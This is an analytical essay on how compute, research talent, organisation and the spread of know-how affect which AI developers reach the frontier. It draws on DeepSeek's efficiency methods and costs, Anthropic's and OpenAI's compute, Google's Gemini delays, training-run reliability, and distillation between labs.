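More generally, stories of expensive failures can mislead readers about how much compute matters. Suppose ten laboratories have a great deal of compute and four reach the frontier, while a thousand have very little and five reach it. A laboratory with plenty of compute is then 80 times as likely to succeed. But compute would seem hardly to matter if journalists wrote about the six expensive failures and the five brilliant small teams. Case studies would leave out the 995 small laboratories that failed, because nobody expected them to succeed.

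We also notice small laboratories mainly when they have exceptional researchers, but we notice Meta regardless. Comparing the two makes it seem that having few chips produces good teams. A shortage of chips may have that effect to some extent, as some Chinese developers claim, but we would see the same pattern even if it didn't.

Looking only at the richest developers creates a different distortion. They all have plenty of compute, so it explains little of the difference between them. An executive at one of these companies can use the comparison to see where to look for improvement, but it would badly mislead a government that wanted to know whether a country with few chips could join them.

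Whether xAI and Meta look like successes or failures also depends on the date. In July 2025 xAI was a success, and people cited Colossus as proof that compute matters more than talent. In May 2026 Second Thoughts counted xAI among the failures and saw "no obvious reason to believe" that Meta would ever produce a leading general model. Five months later Meta ranked second on one index.

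## Small or chip-constrained teams that advanced the frontier

A team with few chips can match an older frontier model cheaply, invent a method that richer developers adopt, or build the best model in the world and stay ahead. Only the third would show that a small team can lead, but people often cite the first two as proof that talent can replace compute. Their most common example is DeepSeek.

Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been money. He wasn't looking for investors, so he had less reason to exaggerate than most laboratory leaders. If he was right, DeepSeek had the money and people to do more research but couldn't legally buy the best chips, which makes it a useful test of how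 far good researchers can get without them.

### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Several of the methods behind V3 reduce the cost of training or running a model.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model is answering users. To write each new token, a model uses all the earlier ones. It avoids repeating work by caching two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In long conversations this cache can fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's model instead stores one much shorter set of numbers per token and learns during training how to rebuild the keys and values from it.

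*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, a 100,000-token conversation therefore takes about 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama. A company can use the saved memory to serve more users with the same chips, or to free some chips for research.

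V3's mixture-of-experts design saves compute by sending each token through only a few of the model's many small sub-networks, called experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

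Google researchers had trained large mixture-of-experts models years earlier. DeepSeek made the experts smaller, added shared ones that process every token, and found a better way to spread tokens evenly among the rest. If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discouraged this with a training penalty that can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a small bonus when choosing where to send a token, and lowers the bonus whenever that expert is overloaded.

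V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory those numbers need and could in theory double the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can ruin the accuracy of all the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. They also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, so they moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip at regular intervals. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the loss in test runs stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

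Because of the H800's slow connections, sending tokens to experts on other machines took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and rearranged the work so that chips could compute on one batch while exchanging data for another.

### GRPO

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method at the time, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. It then rewards the first model for doing better than predicted. GRPO does without the second model. The first model answers the same question many times, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

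A = (R − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

R is the reward for one answer, and A determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 16 of the 64 are right, A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 64 are wrong, A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the question.

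The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO reduces the number of copies of the language model in memory from three to two, but that developers using it often generate far more answers per question, which uses up some of the saving. In DeepSeek's first test, GRPO raised the score of a model with only 7 billion parameters on a set of competition maths problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

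Other researchers soon took up the method. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a variant of it, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) analysed it more than two years after DeepSeek published it. DeepSeek has clearly invented methods that others use. We don't know how much the leading American companies have gained from them, because those companies don't disclose their training methods.

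### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that would cost $5.576 million.

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released on 20 January 2025, from V3's base model at little extra cost. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on an experimental version called R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price per chip-hour.

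*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats an estimate that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. The real advantage was probably much smaller. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared V3 with, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was four to seven times cheaper, but it also came out six months later. Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, so six months of general progress would account for about a threefold saving. That leaves DeepSeek ahead of the trend by a factor of about two at most.

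The reported costs also leave out most of what DeepSeek spent. The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. For example, to check that 8-bit training worked, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of its earlier V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. If both versions trained on all of those tokens, the check took about 8% as much compute as V3's final run. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model, yet the report lists only $10,000 for post-training. R1's total also excludes small-scale tests on older A100 chips.

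We can roughly estimate the missing research costs using data from other developers, where Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending. If V3 had been DeepSeek's only release in a year, those shares would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute. DeepSeek released other models too, so the actual total could be higher.

Staff also cost more than the final training run. The *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has more than 100 authors. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A hundred people on that pay would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, two to four times as much as V3's final training run.

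DeepSeek also had many more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. High-Flyer reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted exports. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, including some weaker ones made for China. If that is right, DeepSeek had far more compute than a university or an ordinary start-up, but at most about an eighth as much as OpenAI, which according to Epoch AI was using the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

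### How close DeepSeek came to leading

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took ten times as much. R1 did about as well as o1 on many tests, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. By then OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1. R1 was therefore an impressive example of catching up with less compute, but DeepSeek didn't take the lead.

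The same is true of V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview in 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times as much as V3 took but less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from 2023.

V4's main innovation reduces the computation and memory needed for long inputs. Some layers merge groups of cached entries and then read only the most relevant merged entries, while others compress the cache much further and read all of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache.

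DeepSeek also relied on other teams' ideas. It trained V4 with Muon, an optimiser that came out of the GPT-2 speed contest and that Moonshot had adapted for large models. It also borrowed hyper-connections, a way of passing information between layers that often made training unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek added a mathematical constraint that stops signals from growing as they move through the network.

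DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by three to six months on reasoning. In its internal tests of multi-step tasks, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Developers have an incentive to present their results favourably, so the real gap is probably at least that large. DeepSeek has kept up with a moving frontier for more than a year, which is harder than matching it once, but has not overtaken it.

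### Mistral, Moonshot and FlashAttention

Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. That December it released Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that, in Mistral's tests, matched or beat both Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Mixtral used only about 13 billion parameters for each token. But GPT-3.5 was a year old by then, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4. Mistral showed other developers how useful an open mixture-of-experts model could be and matched an older frontier with little compute per token, but it hasn't led the field since.

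Moonshot has come closer to the current frontier. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely follows DeepSeek-V3's design, including latent attention, and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost the same as V3. DeepSeek rates V4-Pro about level with the later Kimi K2.6 on tasks with many steps. Because both companies publish their methods, each can skip some experiments the other has already run.

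University researchers can improve other people's models without having a frontier model of their own. In 2022 Tri Dao and four colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published FlashAttention. A model compares tokens in pairs to work out which are relevant to each other. Ordinary software wrote the full table of results to the chip's large but slow memory, then read it back. With 10,000 tokens, the table has 100 million entries. FlashAttention processes the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, so it never stores the whole table. The results are the same apart from rounding.

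PyTorch, the training software that Meta started and much of the industry uses, has included a version of FlashAttention since 2023. Its inventors needed to understand the hardware very well but didn't need a large cluster, because a method that leaves the mathematics unchanged can't become less accurate in a larger model. It is a good example of the innovations Barnett found that took little compute to develop. It helped the companies with the most chips at least as much as it helped small ones, so it advanced the field without making it easier for a small team to lead.

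### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is the best recent example of a company that took the lead with less compute than its main rival, though it was never small. The comparison depends on how we measure compute:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $6.8 billion | 43% |
| Data-centre power, end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 74% |
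| H100 equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,190,000 | 68% |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion planned | $29 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third | 58% |
| Forecast power, end of 2026 | 5–6 gigawatts | 5–6 gigawatts | about equal |

The power figures for 2025 and the forecasts come from Epoch AI. Epoch took its figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic from an internal OpenAI memo, so the estimate is a competitor's. Anthropic's share is lower when measured by spending than by power or chips, perhaps because the company added much of its capacity late in the year.

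Anthropic's models kept up throughout this period. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both at 70 on its index, slightly behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On later versions of the index, Anthropic's best model was two points ahead of OpenAI's in August 2026 and five points ahead in October. By November the two companies' newest models were level on Epoch AI's index.

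These results count against the idea that the company with the most compute always leads, but they don't show that talent can overcome a large disadvantage. With the slope Mertens and colleagues found, the difference in chips at the end of 2025 would raise a score from 50% to 53%. Even the larger difference in spending would raise it only to 57%, while a tenfold difference would raise it to 69%. Slightly better methods or data could easily cancel out OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic, but DeepSeek has to make up for a much larger one.

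The gap in research compute may also have been smaller than the gap in total compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve its roughly one billion users, while Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on R&D. If each company divided its chips in those proportions at the end of the year, Anthropic had about four-fifths as much research compute as OpenAI. Measured by spending over the whole year, it had only about half as much.

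Anthropic's smaller budget was partly a choice. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes Amodei admitting in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", which he presented as responsible. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that investors were rewarding Anthropic's discipline and had become less keen on OpenAI's shares. But demand for Claude soon exceeded what Anthropic could serve, and by the autumn the company was paying high prices for extra capacity at short notice.

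The company could afford this because people were buying its models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look higher by comparison, but its growth is far too large to be explained by accounting. Mistral and the specialised Chinese model developers were each earning less than $1 billion a year by the latest figures.

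Anthropic has used the money it raised to close the gap in compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near future. Having good models with less compute allowed Anthropic to raise the money for more, so we can't assume it would have stayed at the frontier on its earlier budget. Because its compute and talent grew together, its later models are poor evidence about which one limits progress.

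### Whether scarcity makes teams more efficient

Some people argue that DeepSeek did well *because* it had few chips. Epoch AI sets out the case for this but doesn't think the effect is large enough to close a tenfold gap. A team short of compute has more to gain from methods that save compute. It may also take more risks with new methods, because its failed training runs cost much less than a rich laboratory's.

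Some evidence supports both parts of this argument. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to hide communication delays that would have been smaller on chips with faster connections. Meta, which had far more chips, chose not to use a mixture of experts for Llama 3.1 405B, explaining that a simpler design would keep training stable. Meta trained that model with about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3. Nine months after releasing it, Meta released Llama 4, which used a mixture of experts.

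But scarcity wasn't necessary for these ideas. Google had plenty of chips when it developed large mixture-of-experts models. Rich companies also have good reasons to save compute, because a 10% saving is worth billions of dollars a year at OpenAI's current spending. And they publish much less than DeepSeek. If OpenAI found something like latent attention first and kept it secret, outsiders would credit DeepSeek. The public record therefore exaggerates how much of the progress in efficiency comes from teams with few chips.

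We also remember DeepSeek and Moonshot because they succeeded. The same export controls applied to every other Chinese developer, and few of them produced a method that others use. If a chip shortage were enough to make a team inventive, we would expect many more successes. A shortage seems more likely to change what good researchers work on. They put more effort into saving memory and less into ideas they lack the compute to test, some of which might have been more valuable.

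To measure whether a shortage of chips makes researchers more inventive, we would want to follow the same team before and after it lost access to chips. We can't do this with DeepSeek, because Liang founded it after the first export controls had taken effect. A weaker test is to look at what constrained teams do when they can get more compute. Anthropic bought as much as it could, and DeepSeek used three times as much to train V4 as it had for V3, so neither seems to have worried that more chips would make its researchers less inventive.

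## How organisation and execution affect results

Google's position in the AI race has changed much faster than its supply of chips or researchers. It invented the transformer, designs its own AI chips and for nine years owned two of the strongest AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, but OpenAI still overtook it with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Many people blame Google's organisation, and the company's history since then is a good test of that explanation.

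### Two laboratories in one company

In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A month later another part of Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, Google should have used the same compute to train a model about a quarter of the size on nearly four times as much text. Google had probably settled PaLM's size before DeepMind finished its study, but a single language-model team might have caught the problem sooner.

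Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told Patel in 2025 that he had argued in a memo that it was stupid to split chips, people and ideas among several language-model projects. Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times as much as PaLM. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found, this increase would raise a score from 50% to 74%. The merger may have made such a large run possible, so we can't separate its effect from that of compute.

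Google took roughly two more years to compete regularly for first place, and other things changed in the meantime. Its parent company, Alphabet, increased capital spending from $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025. Google also paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors. During the same period, OpenAI publicly showed that reasoning training worked.

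### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4

The merged laboratory then lost its lead and regained it within a year. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis, which made its index harder during the year.

| Date | Event | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Releases Gemini 3 Pro | Narrowly first |
| February 2026 | Releases Gemini 3.1 Pro | First, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro is late | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
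| 30 September 2026 | Announces Gemini 4 Argon | 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and five points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon joins the ranking | First, with 59 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 | Carbon six points behind |

The merger can't explain these changes, because it was in place throughout.

The best account of Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro this summer is a Bloomberg report that draws on ten current and former employees, published in Spanish by Perfil as *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Google held the model back to improve its coding, but new training data meant to help gave disappointing results. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were all building coding tools for developers. Google had at first restricted its engineers' use of Gemini on company software because it feared that secret code would end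 up in the training data. By July it expected them to use AI for coding, but they often ran short of computing capacity because other teams wanted the same chips.

That kind of shortage partly reflects priorities, since few companies have more chips than Google. ETtoday's *Gemini 3.5 Pro為何遲遲未登場？* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, cites a former employee who thought Google was slow to work on agents because it had put so much into defending its search business after ChatGPT. Google denied that low morale had affected its models and said that it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But the people who left were unusually prominent. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that Shazeer went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. On 5 August Dean left too, to start a company with three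 other well-known Google researchers, and Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind.

That month SemiAnalysis judged that Google's chance of regaining the top position had fallen to zero. It blamed departures from the reinforcement learning team and poor allocation of compute, according to 凤凰网's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026). In September Google gave up on releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro and announced Argon instead. A month later Carbon was first. SemiAnalysis published a joking apology in November, though DeepMind researcher Arthur Douillard admitted some of the problems had been real.

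The timing makes it hard to credit the new leadership for Gemini 4's gains. Hassabis was already praising the model's progress in the note that announced his move. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times at the end of November that the gains came largely from investments and bets DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. That would be around May, before he took over and before several of the departures. The people who left may therefore have done some of the work behind Gemini 4.

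Google also trained a bigger model. A spokesperson said that Argon is larger than the earlier Pro models, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described "our most ambitious pre-training run yet", as quoted in Dias's *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (2026). The 23-point gap between Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) therefore reflects more compute as well as whatever Google did better. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI systems that help to build their successors, Google's own chips and the daily involvement of its co-founder Sergey Brin. He didn't say how much each contributed, and as head of the laboratory he has an interest in attributing its success to good strategy.

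Size is less likely to explain the step from Argon to Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Carbon nine points higher than Argon at the same price per token and almost the same cost per task. If the two models are similar in size, most of the gain came from better training. But Google hasn't disclosed their sizes, and a company can charge the same price for models that cost it different amounts to run.

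### Dividing chips among teams

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and 20 teams, and each team wants to run an experiment that needs 20,000 chips for a week. If every team gets 5,000 chips, all the experiments finish after four weeks. If the teams take turns with 20,000 chips each, five experiments finish every week and the average wait falls to two and a half weeks, although the chips do the same amount of work. The laboratory can also use the early results to cancel experiments that no longer make sense. But somebody has to tell five teams to wait until the fourth week, which is harder when the teams belong to different divisions, such as Search and Cloud.

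Researchers who test ideas at increasing scales might try 200 with 0.1% of the final run's compute each, then the best 20 with 1% each and the best two with 10% each. Each round uses 20% of the final run's compute, so the three rounds together use 60%. Testing all 200 ideas at the 10% scale would take as much compute as 20 final runs.

Screening ideas with small tests works only if the tests are reliable. If a good idea has a 90% chance of surviving each of three rounds, it has a 73% chance of surviving them all. With a 70% chance per round, the figure is 34%, and the laboratory unknowingly loses two-thirds of its good ideas. Companies rely on small tests for very large decisions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its largest model from test runs of at most 10²² FLOP, although the final run used 3,800 times as much compute.

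The same arithmetic shows why a company might combine its projects. In a hypothetical company, ten teams each have their own recipe and share 100 units of compute, and the best recipe is three times as efficient as the average one. If each team trains its own model with 10 units, the best model has 30 units of effective compute. If the company uses 2 units to test each recipe and the remaining 80 to train a model with the best one, it gets 240 units of effective compute with the same people, ideas and chips. If it picks an average recipe because of misleading test results, it still gets 80.

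Concentrating researchers on one project risks having them all work on the wrong thing. If Google had put everyone on a single language project in 2017, it might have had nobody free to work on the transformer. Concentration makes most sense once researchers know roughly what works and mainly need to scale it up, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### Keeping the chips busy

Even during a final run, chips do far less work than they could in theory. They wait for data from memory or from each other, and some stages of the calculation leave part of the cluster idle. Engineers track this with model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of operations the model needs per second divided by the number the chips could do at full speed. Google's PaLM paper (2022) gives 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 33% for DeepMind's Gopher and 46% for PaLM. Meta reached 38% to 43% with its largest Llama 3 model. Newer chips and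 software account for some of the difference between GPT-3 and PaLM, so the gap does not only reflect the engineers' skill. PaLM also shows that a company can use its chips efficiently and still train a model with too many parameters for the amount of training data.

Large training runs are also often interrupted. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected ones, and faults in the chips' main memory caused another 72. Because all the chips work on the same model, one failure can stop the whole run, and engineers then have to restart it from the last saved copy.

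Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. If each interruption had taken an hour, Meta would have lost 36% of the period.

This gets harder as clusters grow. If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate, a run would stop unexpectedly every half hour, and a company that took 17 minutes to recover would lose more than half its time. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes software that lets the remaining chips keep working when some fail, and the chips spent about 93% of the training run computing. A company that buys a much larger cluster without this kind of engineering may get little from the extra chips.

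Two imaginary companies with identical clusters show how these losses add up:

| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of theoretical speed while running | 45% | 30% |
| Share of time running | 95% | 80% |
| Share of the work that staff don't have to discard | 95% | 80% |
| Useful share of theoretical compute | 41% | 19% |

Company C gets 2.1 times as much training from the same chips. If scores rise with training at the slope Mertens and colleagues found, that would raise a score from 50% to 56%. Choosing what to train probably matters more, since efficiency varies 41-fold among models from the same company.

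### Whether execution is a third input

Economists often multiply a production function by a productivity term, which they calculate from the output that labour and capital don't explain. "Execution" can easily become the same kind of term when people conclude that a laboratory executes well because its models are good, then use its execution to explain why they are good. Kavukcuoglu said in an interview that "Google is executing" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Few people would have said so in July, when many of the same researchers were already working on Gemini 4.

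Much of what people call execution is part of compute or talent. Good engineers raise utilisation and speed up restarts, which gives a company more useful compute. Mertens and colleagues count most of these gains as compute and other good engineering as part of the developer effect, so their regression splits the same engineers' work between the two.

The remaining factor is coordination, which includes who gets the chips, whether several departments build the same tool, and how soon leaders give up on a disappointing model. A company can't simply buy better coordination, because hiring another excellent researcher doesn't stop departments from duplicating work, and more chips may only give them more to compete for. Coordination therefore deserves to count as a separate cause, though we don't know how large its effect is in AI development.

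Outside AI, researchers have measured the effect of management directly. Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free management advice and found that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The plants started with basic problems, including poor records and disorderly stockrooms, so we can't apply the figure to DeepMind. But the experiment avoided the circular reasoning of inferring good management from good results, because the researchers changed how the plants worked before measuring the results.

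The simplest equivalent for AI companies would be to record how a laboratory works before anyone knows how good its next model is. These records could include the time from proposing an experiment to getting a result, the share of compute going to duplicate projects, and the number of large runs that staff abandon. If these measures predict the next model's score after allowing for compute and staff, execution is more than a label for whatever those two inputs leave unexplained. SemiAnalysis tried an informal version with Google and was badly wrong, perhaps because Google fixed its problems or because those problems had never mattered as much as the new pre-training run.

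Researchers who change employers could help to separate the effects of organisation and talent. Talent explains more of the difference between companies if researchers do equally good work wherever they go, while organisation explains more if the same people achieve more at one company than at another with similar compute. Shazeer has now worked on language models at Google, at a start-up and at OpenAI, but one career proves little, and people tend to leave when a project is already going badly. A useful study would need many moves in both directions.

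A laboratory could get a clearer answer from a variant of Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment. It would give every team the same compute budget, but randomly assign half the teams to use fixed shares of the chips and the other half to take turns. It would then count how many of each group's methods still worked at the next scale.

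## How quickly know-how passes between developers

A better method gives a company an advantage only until its rivals adopt it. If rivals usually copy a method within six months, a researcher's breakthrough gives their employer a lead of about half a year, plus the time the others need to train a new model. A lead in compute can last much longer, because a rival has to find the money, chips and electricity to match it. If copying is fast, a company with exceptional researchers could still stay ahead, but only if they kept making breakthroughs.

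### Papers, open models and people

When a developer publishes a method, competitors can start using it at once. DeepSeek described V3's design in December 2024, and Moonshot released a trillion-parameter model with nearly the same design seven months later. But publication helps rich companies as much as poor ones. Epoch AI points out that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature. These laboratories publish little about their own training, so they probably learn more from published research than they contribute to it.

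An open-weight release passes on more than a paper does, because other developers can examine the trained network and build on it without paying for the original training. It doesn't reveal the training data or the failed experiments. One release can also prompt others. Baidu, a Chinese developer that had committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

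Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how soon know-how brought by new staff improves a developer's models. Meta released a model far stronger than Llama 4 about nine months after its hiring spree, although it had also bought more chips. Epoch AI notes that some people leave OpenAI for smaller developers such as Mistral, while academics leave universities for companies with far more compute. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

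### Reconstruction from hints

Developers can also work out a secret method from the outside. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing it too.

In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, far outperformed its competitors, but gave only an outline of how it worked. Outsiders knew roughly what kind of network it used, but not the exact design or the training methods. Working from that outline, a small academic team recovered much of the advance, though not all of it, and published its own version, RoseTTAFold, about seven months later, on the day DeepMind released the details. Epoch AI puts average accuracy scores at 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that the academics used about half as much compute.

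Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and several other developers released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If this rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months before it released its first reasoning model on work other than discovering the method. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its head start was longer than the gap between release dates.

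Open-weight developers took much longer to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of coding tasks called WeirdML, found that they needed more than a year, until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model with nearly twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek needed very little extra compute to turn V3 into R1. These two cases suggest that a method can spread within months if applying it to an existing model takes little extra compute, but that competitors have to wait for a bigger cluster when a model is better mainly because it is bigger.

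### Distillation and its limits

With distillation, a follower doesn't have to learn the leader's method. Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities that a stronger model gives to every possible next token, but people now also use it for training on the stronger model's answers alone.

DeepSeek demonstrated the technique with R1. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to fine-tune several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (competition maths), MATH (a broader set of maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

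| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model still does well on MATH, but on GPQA it scores only nine points above random guessing among four answers. Small models can store fewer facts, and OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. The loss of ability therefore depends on the test, and a developer can make distillation look better than it is by choosing a favorable one.

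The saving in compute can be large. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the 14-billion-parameter model, two-fifths of what R1 took. Fine-tuning it on 4 billion tokens adds about 0.02% to Alibaba's total. Once R1 exists, a company with a decent base model can acquire much of R1's reasoning ability with very little extra compute.

Epoch AI thinks distillation cuts the compute needed for a wide range of abilities several-fold, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although the gap is wider on some benchmarks.

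Imitation also has limits that more data won't remove. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning besides imitation to reason well in many settings, and a follower has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training itself. A follower also can't distil a model that the leader doesn't let it use.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Yusuf Mahmood said that OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others the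 same month.

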